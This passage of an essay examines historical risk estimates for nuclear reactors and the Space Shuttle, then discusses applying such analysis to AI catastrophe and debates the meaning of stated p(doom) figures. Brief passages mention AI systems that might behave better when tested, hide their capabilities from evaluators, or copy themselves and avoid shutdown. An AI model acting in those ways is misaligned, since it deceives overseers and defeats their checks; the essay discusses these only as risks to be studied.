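The reviewers' harshest example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000, and Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods fail together. If rods fail independently, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this choice "boggles the mind". The ordinary average would have been about one in two million, 500 times as high. The error for the whole shutdown system was much smaller. Using a real fault at a German reactor, the reviewers estimated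 that the system would fail four to five times as often as the study had assumed.

Lewis and colleagues also doubted the study's conclusion that fires added little to the risk. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems, and workers repaired the valves they needed only just in time. Rasmussen's team calculated a 1-in-300 chance that the fire would have melted the core, partly by treating the moment when four valves failed as random, although they failed because they had run out of compressed air. The reviewers compared this to giving a car that gets 250 miles from one tank of petrol a 15% chance of getting 500 from the next.

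The reviewers accepted personal judgement in principle. They accepted engineers' estimates for individual steps, and pointed out that betting odds on horses match race results remarkably well. But the engineers were judging familiar events, and none of them had guessed the overall chance of a core melt. Where data were scarce, the reviewers preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number.

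Their other main criticism was of the executive summary, the only part most politicians and members of the public read. It compared reactors with car crashes, hurricanes and lightning in what Lewis and colleagues called a "soothing tone", and included too little about uncertainty. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, some officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, although the method was better suited to finding weak points.

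On 18 January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It also said, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. In 1975, it had praised the same estimate as "objective and meaningful". Staff could still use the method to rank accident paths if they had adequate data for the comparison.

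### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down after a fault in its water supply. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had found that the main elements of the accident (small leaks, human error and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) all contributed heavily to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Regulators therefore had a useful ranking of the dangers but had made too little use of it.

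The study did not anticipate the accident in detail. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, write that the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem. Rasmussen's team had left this out when estimating how often emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core. A regulator who followed the study would have worked on small leaks and operators' mistakes, but might not have improved the instruments.

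If the estimate was right, the accident was surprising, but not surprising enough to refute the estimate. A month before the accident, Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, had counted about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation. The chance of a melt in that time was 2% at a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, and 10% at one per 4,000, the upper end of the study's margin.

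Some analysts thought the study had exaggerated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry reply to the reviewers, concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper published in *Nuclear Technology* two years after Three Mile Island, still concluded that the core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

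Later experience suggests that it was. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the study's rate. The first two happened within 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times its rate. The comparison is rough, because the study did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet reactor design, and Fukushima counts as one accident although three cores melted. An estimate within about a factor of ten was a respectable result for an event nobody had seen. But nobody could have known in 1975 that the study would come that close, and a reader who trusted the factor of five would still have been too confident.

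### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

NASA's Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

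NASA had never lost a Shuttle before, but it could draw on the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 24, had failed. After allowing for early design faults and careful inspection, Feynman thought that a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable for each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, but that 1 in 1,000 probably was not. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

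The engineers disagreed among themselves too. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance of main engine failure, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. Managers gave 1 in 100,000, the same as their figure for the whole Shuttle. Those two figures are consistent only if the boosters and everything else added almost no risk, or if crews could survive most engine failures.

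The flight record could separate some of these estimates. The table assumes that the chance of a loss was the same on every flight.

| Chance of loss per flight | Probability of no loss in the first 24 flights | Probability of exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.0001% |

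The first 24 flights were all safe, which favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers' by only about 1.3 to 1. A single loss then favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and retired the rest in 2011. The full record makes constant loss rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 both untenable, but it can't distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 100.

Before the accident, the best warnings came from damage that had not yet caused a loss. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. A ring could withstand erosion three times as deep in a test, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood the joint. He suspected that managers either wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding or sincerely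 believed their figure because they had lost touch with their engineers.

After the shuttle programme ended, NASA's Teri Hamlin recalculated the risk at earlier dates using what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights. Benjamin and colleagues report that the recalculated chance of losing the crew on the first flight was 1 in 12. One early analysis had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in 35. According to Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes.

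Hindsight may have made these estimates too high. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, NASA should have expected to lose about two shuttles in the first 25 flights. Even if the risk had dropped to 1 in 100 right after *Challenger*, the other 110 flights would have brought the expected total to about three. NASA actually lost two. That difference could easily be luck, but the risk fell more gradually, so the estimates probably imply more than three losses.

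The Shuttle also shows that a ranking of risks can be wrong. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before *Challenger* was about five times the figure a detailed analysis would have produced at the time. If so, about four fifths of the danger came from causes that the analysis would have missed or badly underrated, mainly those that later destroyed the two Shuttles. Engineers who worked down the analysis's ranking could have spent years on the other fifth. Rankings are therefore safest for comparing dangers that analysts have already found and have similar data on.

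### Trying the same method on AI

Reactor analysts knew that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, so they could work backwards from that one event. Researchers know of no single event that every AI catastrophe would require. A catastrophe might begin with a system that seeks power, a person who uses AI to build a weapon, or many companies that rely on the same faulty model. Researchers have not agreed on a list of such routes, and a total probability can't include a route that nobody has listed.

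Failure rates for the individual parts are also harder to measure for AI. A company can count how often its monitoring software misses misbehaviour that researchers have planted, much as engineers count pump failures. But a capable AI system, unlike a pump, might behave better because someone is testing it. The count also describes current models, and the catastrophe people worry about usually involves much more powerful ones. Carlsmith's chain of six steps resembles one path through an event tree, but he used his judgement instead of failure data at every branch.

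Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* comes closer to a probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for Rasmussen's kind of analysis. Its steps from misalignment to harm resemble the branches of an event tree, but most have verbal ratings that aren't based on fault trees or measured failure rates. Two of its main reasons for reassurance assume that models can't hide what they can do. If that assumption is wrong, both reasons fail together, just as two pumps can fail together when the same mechanic sets them up incorrectly.

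Finding a shared weakness of this kind is useful even without a credible estimate of the total risk. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with certain valves was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now gives such analysis a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement. An AI company could discover that two safeguards depend on the same monitor and separate them without knowing whether the overall risk is 0.1% or 10%.

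Much of the improvement in rockets came from failures that engineers survived and studied. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault that appeared. The American rocket Thor lost five of its first ten flights. Its successor, Delta, had few surprises at first because its designers had replaced the parts that failed on Thor. Developers could learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but only about dangers that show up in small accidents first.

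## What a stated number says about the speaker

Feynman suspected that NASA's managers might have chosen their 1-in-100,000 estimate to protect the agency's funding. Critics of p(doom) similarly suspect that people who give high estimates of AI catastrophe choose the number to show whose side they are on.

The signalling claim has three versions, any of which can be true without the others. Speakers may choose a number to show allegiance. Hearers may take the number as a sign of allegiance, whatever the speaker intended. And a precise figure may make a speaker seem better informed than a phrase like "a serious risk". For example, a researcher may arrive at 10% through honest work, and a hearer may still conclude only that the researcher is a "doomer".

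### What "only a signal" would mean

A stated number signals only allegiance if each camp would give the same numbers whether AI looked dangerous or safe. Suppose 90% of a worried camp and 10% of a relaxed camp give a high number whatever the evidence. If the camps are equally large, someone who gives a high number has a 90% chance of belonging to the worried camp. If the relaxed camp is nine times as large, the chance is 50%. In both cases the hearer learns nothing about the risk, because just as many people would have given a high number if AI were harmless.

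Now suppose the evidence slightly affects the answers people give. In the worried camp, 95% give a high number when the evidence looks bad and 85% when it looks good. In the relaxed camp, the figures are 15% and 5%. If good and bad evidence are equally likely, people in the worried camp are still nine times as likely as people in the relaxed camp to give a high number, but the number is now also evidence about the risk. It favours bad evidence by only 95 to 85 when it comes from the worried camp, and by 3 to 1 when it comes from the relaxed camp.

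A close link between people's numbers and their camps therefore doesn't prove that the numbers only signal, but it does mean that listeners should pay most attention to people whose number is unusual for their camp. The example also assumes that evidence doesn't affect which camp people join. If many joined because an argument persuaded them, learning someone's camp is itself weak evidence about the argument.

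### Precision as a sign of knowledge

In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether precise numbers make people seem confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes the two experiments. In one, participants saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and judged those who gave more digits, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21, to be more confident. In the other, participants guessed prices with the help of suggestions from an audience. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* adds that the 163 paid participants chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60.

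Their preference was reasonable, because precision is often a reliable cue. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision was informative even alongside people's ratings of their confidence. But nobody can know the chance of an AI catastrophe as precisely as a well-informed person can know a distance or a price.

People partly allow for this difference. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, writes that most people expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting, and may trust vague predictions more when outcomes vary a lot. In studies of weather forecasts, people trusted a range more than a single figure. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. In two experiments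 in *Context, precision, and social perception*, the impression a precise number made also depended on the setting.

Most public estimates of AI catastrophe are round numbers, such as 10% or 50%, which people can easily take as approximate. An essayist who gives 2.6%, as one did on an effective altruism forum, seems to claim more knowledge. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, discusses a similar worry, using the example of a quick guess that there is a 12% chance the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan. Rounding to 10% or writing "pretty unlikely" would make it clearer that this is a guess, but Lewis would rather keep the 12% and state separately how firm it is. A forecaster could write, "12%, but an hour's reading might take me to 5% or 25%".

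Whether a speaker gives a number at all may affect listeners more than whether that number is 10% or 12%. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015), 1,116 American adults saw a mock news page. Most saw an advertisement on the page about how many climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, while a control group saw one for a mobile phone. Everyone then estimated the share of climate scientists who agree and rated their certainty in that estimate from 0 to 100.

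| Advertisement | Average estimate of agreement | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 63% | 49 |
| "An overwhelming majority" of climate scientists | 62% | 46 |
| "97.5%" of climate scientists | 78% | 68 |

The phrase had no apparent effect, while the number raised people's estimates and their certainty. Myers and colleagues also found that more precise statements raised estimates further, but they warn that precision may not have been the cause, because those statements mostly gave larger numbers too.

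The messages raised estimates about equally among liberals and conservatives. This suggests that even on a partisan subject, people treated a number as information about the world and not just as a sign of the speaker's politics. But the advertisement reported a count of scientists' opinions and carried a scientific association's logo, so people may be more suspicious of one person's guess about extinction.

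Speakers can also protect their reputations by using numbers. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* describes experiments in which an event happened after a forecaster had given it a low probability. People rated the forecaster as more credible if the forecast had been "20%" or "10%–30%" than if it had been "unlikely". Although a number may make a mistake easier to measure, this result gives speakers a selfish reason to use one even when they know little.

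### When reputation changes the forecast

Wanting to seem well informed can also change the number a person gives. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models this with forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and a forecaster's private research points to 6%. If the general expectation and the research are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 4%, halfway between them.

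An audience that assumes forecasters are honest can infer from a forecast of 4% that the research pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so the research will probably look two points too high. If the forecaster announces 3% instead, the audience will infer that the research pointed to 4%, which will probably look more accurate. A forecaster who cares about reputation therefore has a reason to announce a number closer to what everyone already expected.

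A contest has the opposite effect. If only the closest forecaster wins a prize and most rivals have stayed near 2%, someone whose unusual forecast turns out to be right will have less competition. Each forecaster therefore gives too much weight to their private research. These results come from applying the paper's formulas to the example.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on own research | Forecast |
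|---|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 50% | 4% |
| To seem well informed to an audience that expects honesty | 25% | 3% |
| To win a contest with very many rivals | 62% | 4.5% |

The 3% forecast works only if the audience doesn't notice the trick. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once the audience allows for it, forecasters can no longer credibly convey all their information, and their forecasts become vaguer. In the simplest case, they can credibly say only "high" or "low". If the general expectation and the research are each typically wrong by about two points, the audience expects growth of 3.1% after hearing "high" and 0.9% after hearing "low". The audience can't tell whether the research pointed to 4% or 6%, but the forecasts are not biased in either direction.

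Forecasters who know they are talented have a separate reason to exaggerate. Well-informed people stray further from the general expectation, so an extreme forecast can make someone look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a finding that older economic forecasters deviate more from the consensus. This fits the idea, since older forecasters have had longer to learn how good they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen also cite studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as the contest model predicts.

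*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people were more truthful when the answer was more uncertain and when their evaluators expected the truth. This fits the theory, because forecasters have less reason to move towards a general expectation when it is weak. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation and contests in one model and adds a third motive, a bias towards a particular conclusion.

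These motives could make stated estimates of AI risk too similar within a group and too different in public. A researcher who believes the risk is 3%, but whose colleagues mostly say 20%, might say 10% to avoid looking ignorant. A podcast guest competing for attention who believes 60% might say 95%, and one who believes 2% might say zero.

The comparison with economic forecasters is limited in an important way, because their forecasts can eventually be checked against actual growth. Nobody would be left after human extinction to judge who was well informed, so an audience can compare a p(doom) only with its own opinion. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss an older model by Canice Prendergast that seems closer to this situation. In it, a boss judges workers' reports against the boss's own information, so workers become "yes-men" who report what they think the boss already believes. In a community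 that rewards agreement, people would likewise move towards the community's usual number, even if it were wrong.

### The case against asking for the number

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way for people in AI safety to signal "identity and commitment to the cause". They add that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They suspect that most forecasts still reflect what people believed when they entered the field, because there has been little evidence that could change their minds.

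Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about selection as much as signalling. Someone who joined a community because they already believed 30% is being honest when they say "30%", but a poll of that community would give a misleading picture of what people in general believe. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, which they defend by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI development. That policy position doesn't show that low numbers are any more sincere, since an investor or a company spokesman can say "under 1%" to look level-headed.

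Some people who take the danger seriously dislike the number too. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, calls the term "actively harmful" to discussion of extinction risk. He argues that using it now marks membership in one subculture and that everyone else finds it easy to attack. Once people treat everyone who worries about extinction as a single group, they take one member's bad argument as a reason to dismiss the rest.

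Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, agrees. In a post reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares the number's social role to that of a "weird astrological sign". He adds that two people with the same number may expect completely different outcomes, that few people have the training to give such a number meaningfully, and that forcing an intuition into a percentage may distort it. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. The same page quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who refused to give an interviewer a number because the habit of asking "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

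Readers pointed out that Yudkowsky's question also has problems. It doesn't specify whose policy he means, and a policy can reduce a risk without removing it. One of these readers dislikes p(doom) as well, partly because people in each camp often say they should ignore anyone whose number is too high or too low. If so, using the number is especially harmful because it leads each camp to ignore the people whose agreement would be most informative.

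Another suggestion is to replace the percentage with two plus or minus signs, one for whether there is plenty of time before dangerous AI arrives and one for whether it will be easy to align. Someone who expects little time and a hard problem would answer "minus, minus". This gives listeners some idea of *why* a person is worried, but people could just as easily use the signs to show which group they belong to.

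A number can also mislead listeners about what the speaker wants others to do. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 60% if companies race ahead and 2% if they slow down, and is 95% sure they will slow down. Their overall estimate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%. A listener might take "5%" to mean that slowing down is unnecessary, although the estimate is low because the speaker expects companies to slow down. A critic of p(doom) who wrote on LessWrong in 2026 reports meeting people who reason like this. The critic also worries about leaders who predict that their rivals won't slow down, because listeners may reasonably conclude that those leaders don't intend to either.

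### Counting the same evidence twice

The same critic argues that exchanging numbers can make a group less accurate even when everyone is sincere. Suppose three researchers independently arrive at 2%, 10% and 30%, which average 14%. They then announce their estimates in turn, and each later speaker moves halfway towards the average of the numbers already announced.

| Speaker | Independent estimate | Announced estimate |
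|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 10% | 6% |
| Third | 30% | 17% |
| Average | 14% | 8.3% |

The first researcher's opinion now makes up 62.5% of the average instead of a third, because it is also part of the other two answers. If the researcher who thought 30% had spoken first, the average would have been too high instead of too low. The group also looks more united than it is, because the announced estimates range only from 2% to 17%, even though one researcher thought 30%.

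Each later speaker may have been sensible to adjust, because other people's opinions are evidence. But it is a mistake to average the announced numbers as if they were independent. Surveys can prevent some of this error by asking people first for an estimate based only on their own reasoning, and then for one that also considers everyone else's estimates. The two can be very different. The critic, for example, can't describe a believable way for superintelligence to go well, and in that sense has a p(doom) of 100%, but gives a much lower number after allowing for the possibility of being wrong.

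The critic would prefer people to exchange the evidence that changed their minds. A probability shared without that evidence can move a hearer in the wrong direction. A pessimist might start with odds of 99:1 that humanity will go extinct, then learn of a safety technique that favours survival by 11:1. The new odds are 9:1, so the pessimist says "90%". A hearer who started at 10% and averaged the two numbers would move up to 50%. But if the hearer agreed about the strength of the evidence, their odds of extinction should fall from 1:9 to 1:99, or 1%.

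This is a strong argument against averaging strangers' numbers, but a weaker one against stating them. People rarely know how strongly a single discovery favours survival, so "11 to 1" may be as much of a guess as "90%". A hearer can also learn from the final number that the pessimist is still very worried, which helps predict what the pessimist will do next.

### What defenders think the answer is good for

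Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates* and asks guests for their p(doom), accepts part of the criticism. Shapira thinks arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if nearly everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of the show's guests answer outside that range or object to giving a probability at all. Shapira estimates that the question yields only about one bit of information, but considers that bit very useful.

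A yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests are outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside it provides 0.92 bits, so Shapira's description is about right. The description also resembles the vague but honest forecasts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Audiences may not be able to trust the difference between 30% and 40%, but they can still learn something from the difference between 0.1% and 40%.

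A guest's stated probability is evidence about the guest, and not directly about AI. Shapira thinks it often explains the guest's views on policy, and gives as an example a debate between Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball. Shapira thinks their disagreement became much clearer when Tegmark answered above 90% and Ball below 0.1%. Their numbers may have led to their policies. But people may also prefer a number that supports the view of regulation they already hold, such as a low one if they dislike regulation. A single debate can't separate these explanations.

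*In partial defence of p(doom)* also treats a person's estimate as a way to learn about them. Its author asks employees of AI companies for their number to decide what to discuss next. If the answer is 80%, they discuss what the employee should do. An answer below 1% suggests to the author that the employee doesn't know the arguments. The main benefit is that the question leads naturally to "why?". The author concedes that people may copy each other's estimates and hesitate to admit an unpopular one, and doesn't recommend spreading the term "p(doom)".

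A stated number is a useful clue about the speaker only if the questioner asks why and listens to the answer. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had spent months on the arguments, and their median estimate was still below 1%. Anyone who took that number as a sign of ignorance would have been wrong and would have missed their reasons.

Asking for a number can also bring out worries that people usually keep to themselves, because a number makes it harder to understate them out of politeness. A commenter on LessWrong describes cheerful safety researchers who seldom mention how dangerous they think the situation is, but who reveal that they expect disaster when asked for a number. If someone asks them only how high the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist might about a very different danger. Teigen describes similar understatement in medicine, where a doctor may tell a patient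 that a tumour is "possibly" malignant while thinking that it probably is.

Replacing numbers with words wouldn't stop people from signalling, and it might encourage them to slant what they say. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments. In one, members of the public described the probabilities of abstract events to other people, and in the other, academic researchers described papers' findings to policymakers. When the senders had an incentive to persuade, they were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers. They also slanted their words more than their numbers, and their messages persuaded the recipients.

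Words can also imply advice that numbers leave out. In an experiment that Teigen reviews, participants decided whether to recommend a new treatment for a woman with migraine. Nearly everyone recommended it after reading that there was "some possibility" it would help, compared with 58% of those who saw a number and only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" the treatment would help. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. A speaker can therefore push listeners in one direction more easily with a phrase than with a number.

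These experiments are the best answer to critics who would drop the numbers, but they may overstate how honestly people report numeric estimates of AI risk. The senders studied by Thaler and colleagues had a numeric estimate to pass on, so changing it would have meant misreporting it. Someone asked about extinction has no such figure, and can choose 5% or 30% without feeling dishonest.

### Telling a belief from a badge

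If people give numbers only to show allegiance, their numbers should change when they change camps but not when the evidence changes. Members of the same camp should give similar numbers. Their bets and sacrifices should also fit some other number better than the one they state.

The evidence on whether people change their estimates is mixed. Few people in the 2022 tournament changed theirs much, despite months of debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that starting beliefs mostly determine the estimates. But some people revise their numbers without changing sides. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, and the concerned group's estimate in the 2023 project on disagreement fell from 25% to 20%.

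Honest people with different starting assumptions would also keep disagreeing. Suppose one person begins at 0.1%, another begins at 20%, and both see evidence that favours catastrophe by 2 to 1. The first should move to 0.2% and the second to 33%. They have responded equally to the evidence, but the first person's number has barely changed and the gap between them has grown. If the evidence is weak, or both had already taken it into account, neither should move much.

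A fairer test is to have people commit in advance to how specific evidence would change their estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 project did this when they said their estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. If that happens and the sceptics neither raise their estimate nor give a new reason, the case that evidence doesn't affect their estimate will be much stronger. The same applies to a worried researcher who promises to become less worried after some success in alignment and then doesn't.

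The college graduates' median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million although neither their camp nor the evidence about AI had changed, so neither allegiance nor a firm belief can explain the fall. They probably had no definite number in mind and made one up to suit the question, so a number can be unreliable even when the person giving it isn't signaling anything.

Estimates vary far too much within each group to be simply a badge of membership. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. The medians of the experts and the superforecasters differed by a factor of only eight. The groups also overlapped considerably, since a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more and a quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less. However, profession is only a rough guide to allegiance. Many of the experts had attended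 an effective altruism meetup and many had not, so they may have included two camps. Comparing the spread of estimates between attendees and non-attendees would be more informative.

Bets on extinction are hard to arrange because nobody could collect afterwards. Someone who expects a catastrophe could instead take money now and repay more later if people are still alive. At ordinary interest of 5% a year, a £100 loan would cost £163 after ten years. The fair repayment would be £326 for someone who gives a 50% chance of extinction in that time, £181 at 10%, and £165 at 1%. Such a loan could expose someone who says "50%" without believing it, but it could hardly distinguish 1% from 10%, especially since people also differ in how much they want money now.

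Short-range forecasts are easier to score. The participants in the 2022 tournament who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future. They may have wanted to avoid early embarrassment, or they may have sincerely thought the danger would arrive later.

Choices that involve sacrifice are better evidence than words, but they are often hard to interpret. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is some reason to think his alarm was sincere. Hubinger stayed to lead alignment research, which is consistent with sincerely holding his estimate of more than 10%, because someone who believed it might think the job was the best way to reduce the danger. Gowers committed to AI safety without having a number.

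A more direct test would compare public estimates with anonymous ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest this for economic forecasters, and a survey of AI researchers could do it by telling a random half that their answers will appear under their names. If researchers in worried communities gave higher numbers with their names attached, and researchers at companies that play down the danger gave lower ones, allegiance would be affecting the public figures, and the size of the difference would measure how much.

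## Using an uncertain number in policy decisions

A person can state a probability sincerely and still give a government no good reason to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that no existing estimate of the risk of extinction from AI gives governments a good reason to act. They limit this argument to governments because governments can force people to obey. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies and other private bodies using them.

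### Why coercion needs a justified number

The argument begins with a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts people because of a probability therefore owes them an explanation, especially if the policy burdens some people far more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restrictions on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger they may think imaginary.

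They claim that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory, or a record of good forecasts. Car insurers use past frequencies, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Estimates of asteroid risk combine frequencies with theory. Scientists extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

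Nothing comparable exists for extinction from AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. No accepted theory provides a probability either, and they doubt that people who are good at forecasting elections can forecast such a different event. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely.

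### Replies to the argument

A state that leaves AI companies alone lets them impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Those people may find "the risk is negligible" as controversial as a company finds "the risk is 10%". The principle about freedom therefore favours inaction only if the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it does, and criminal courts similarly put the burden on the prosecution. But for new medicines, governments often put it on the companies, which have to test a drug before they can sell it. Who should bear the burden for AI is a political question that a better forecast wouldn't settle.

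A government also doesn't have to justify an exact figure. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value. An estimate of "more than 0.1%" is much easier to defend than one of "3%", although a sceptic can still ask why the risk isn't one in a million.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that there is evidence for estimating the risk of unprecedented events. They use near misses, statistical models and trends in technology to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. A manager at the forecasting website Metaculus made a similar point in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that governments have to think about how a war might turn nuclear, although nuclear weapons have been used in only one war.

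The reply also describes how Metaculus forecasters handled conflicting evidence about Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, they gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The forecast summarized the evidence well, but forecasters had news reports to follow and knew the question would be settled within about a year. An invasion also resembles past events far more than human extinction does.

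Another example in the reply accidentally contains the kind of contradiction that numbers can expose. In it, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a one-in-100,000 risk, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate.

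Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that every estimate is unreliable, it doesn't follow that governments should act as if the risk were low. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase a risk that nobody can estimate. Another imagined a spaceship of giant aliens landing. Officials would have no data, but people would expect them to keep the aliens away from the population until they knew more. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. That 1% is the chance of building the technology, so the chance of extinction could be much lower.

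These are good objections to treating ignorance as a reason to do nothing, but they don't show which precautions are worthwhile. Restricting AI could also do great harm, for example by delaying new medicines, and that harm is just as hard to estimate. A government that knows nothing about either danger therefore has no more reason to ban AI than to do nothing.

Any policy choice implies a limit on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a limit of their own when they discuss Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist at 15%. They write that 15% is about a thousand times higher than the figure they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which puts their limit near 0.015%. A government that rejects a precaution because the danger is too small has also judged the risk to be below some figure, even if it never states one.

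### When the size of the number matters

How high the risk must be to justify a policy depends on the policy. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm worth *L*, and a policy would reduce that probability by a fraction *f*. On average, the policy is worth its cost, *C*, if *p* × *f* × *L* is greater than *C*.

If a catastrophe as bad as losing 50 years of world output has probability *p*, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk has an expected benefit of *p* × 0.1 × 50, or 5*p* years of output. If the policy costs 0.5% of one year's output, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when *p* is above 0.1%. If it costs 10%, *p* must be above 2%. The table uses three earlier estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and gives every amount as a share of one year's world output.

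| Estimate | Expected benefit | Net gain if the policy costs 0.5% | Net gain if the policy costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million (graduates answering "1 in X") | 0.00002% | −0.5% | −10% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1.9% | +1.4% | −8.1% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 15% | +14.5% | +5% |

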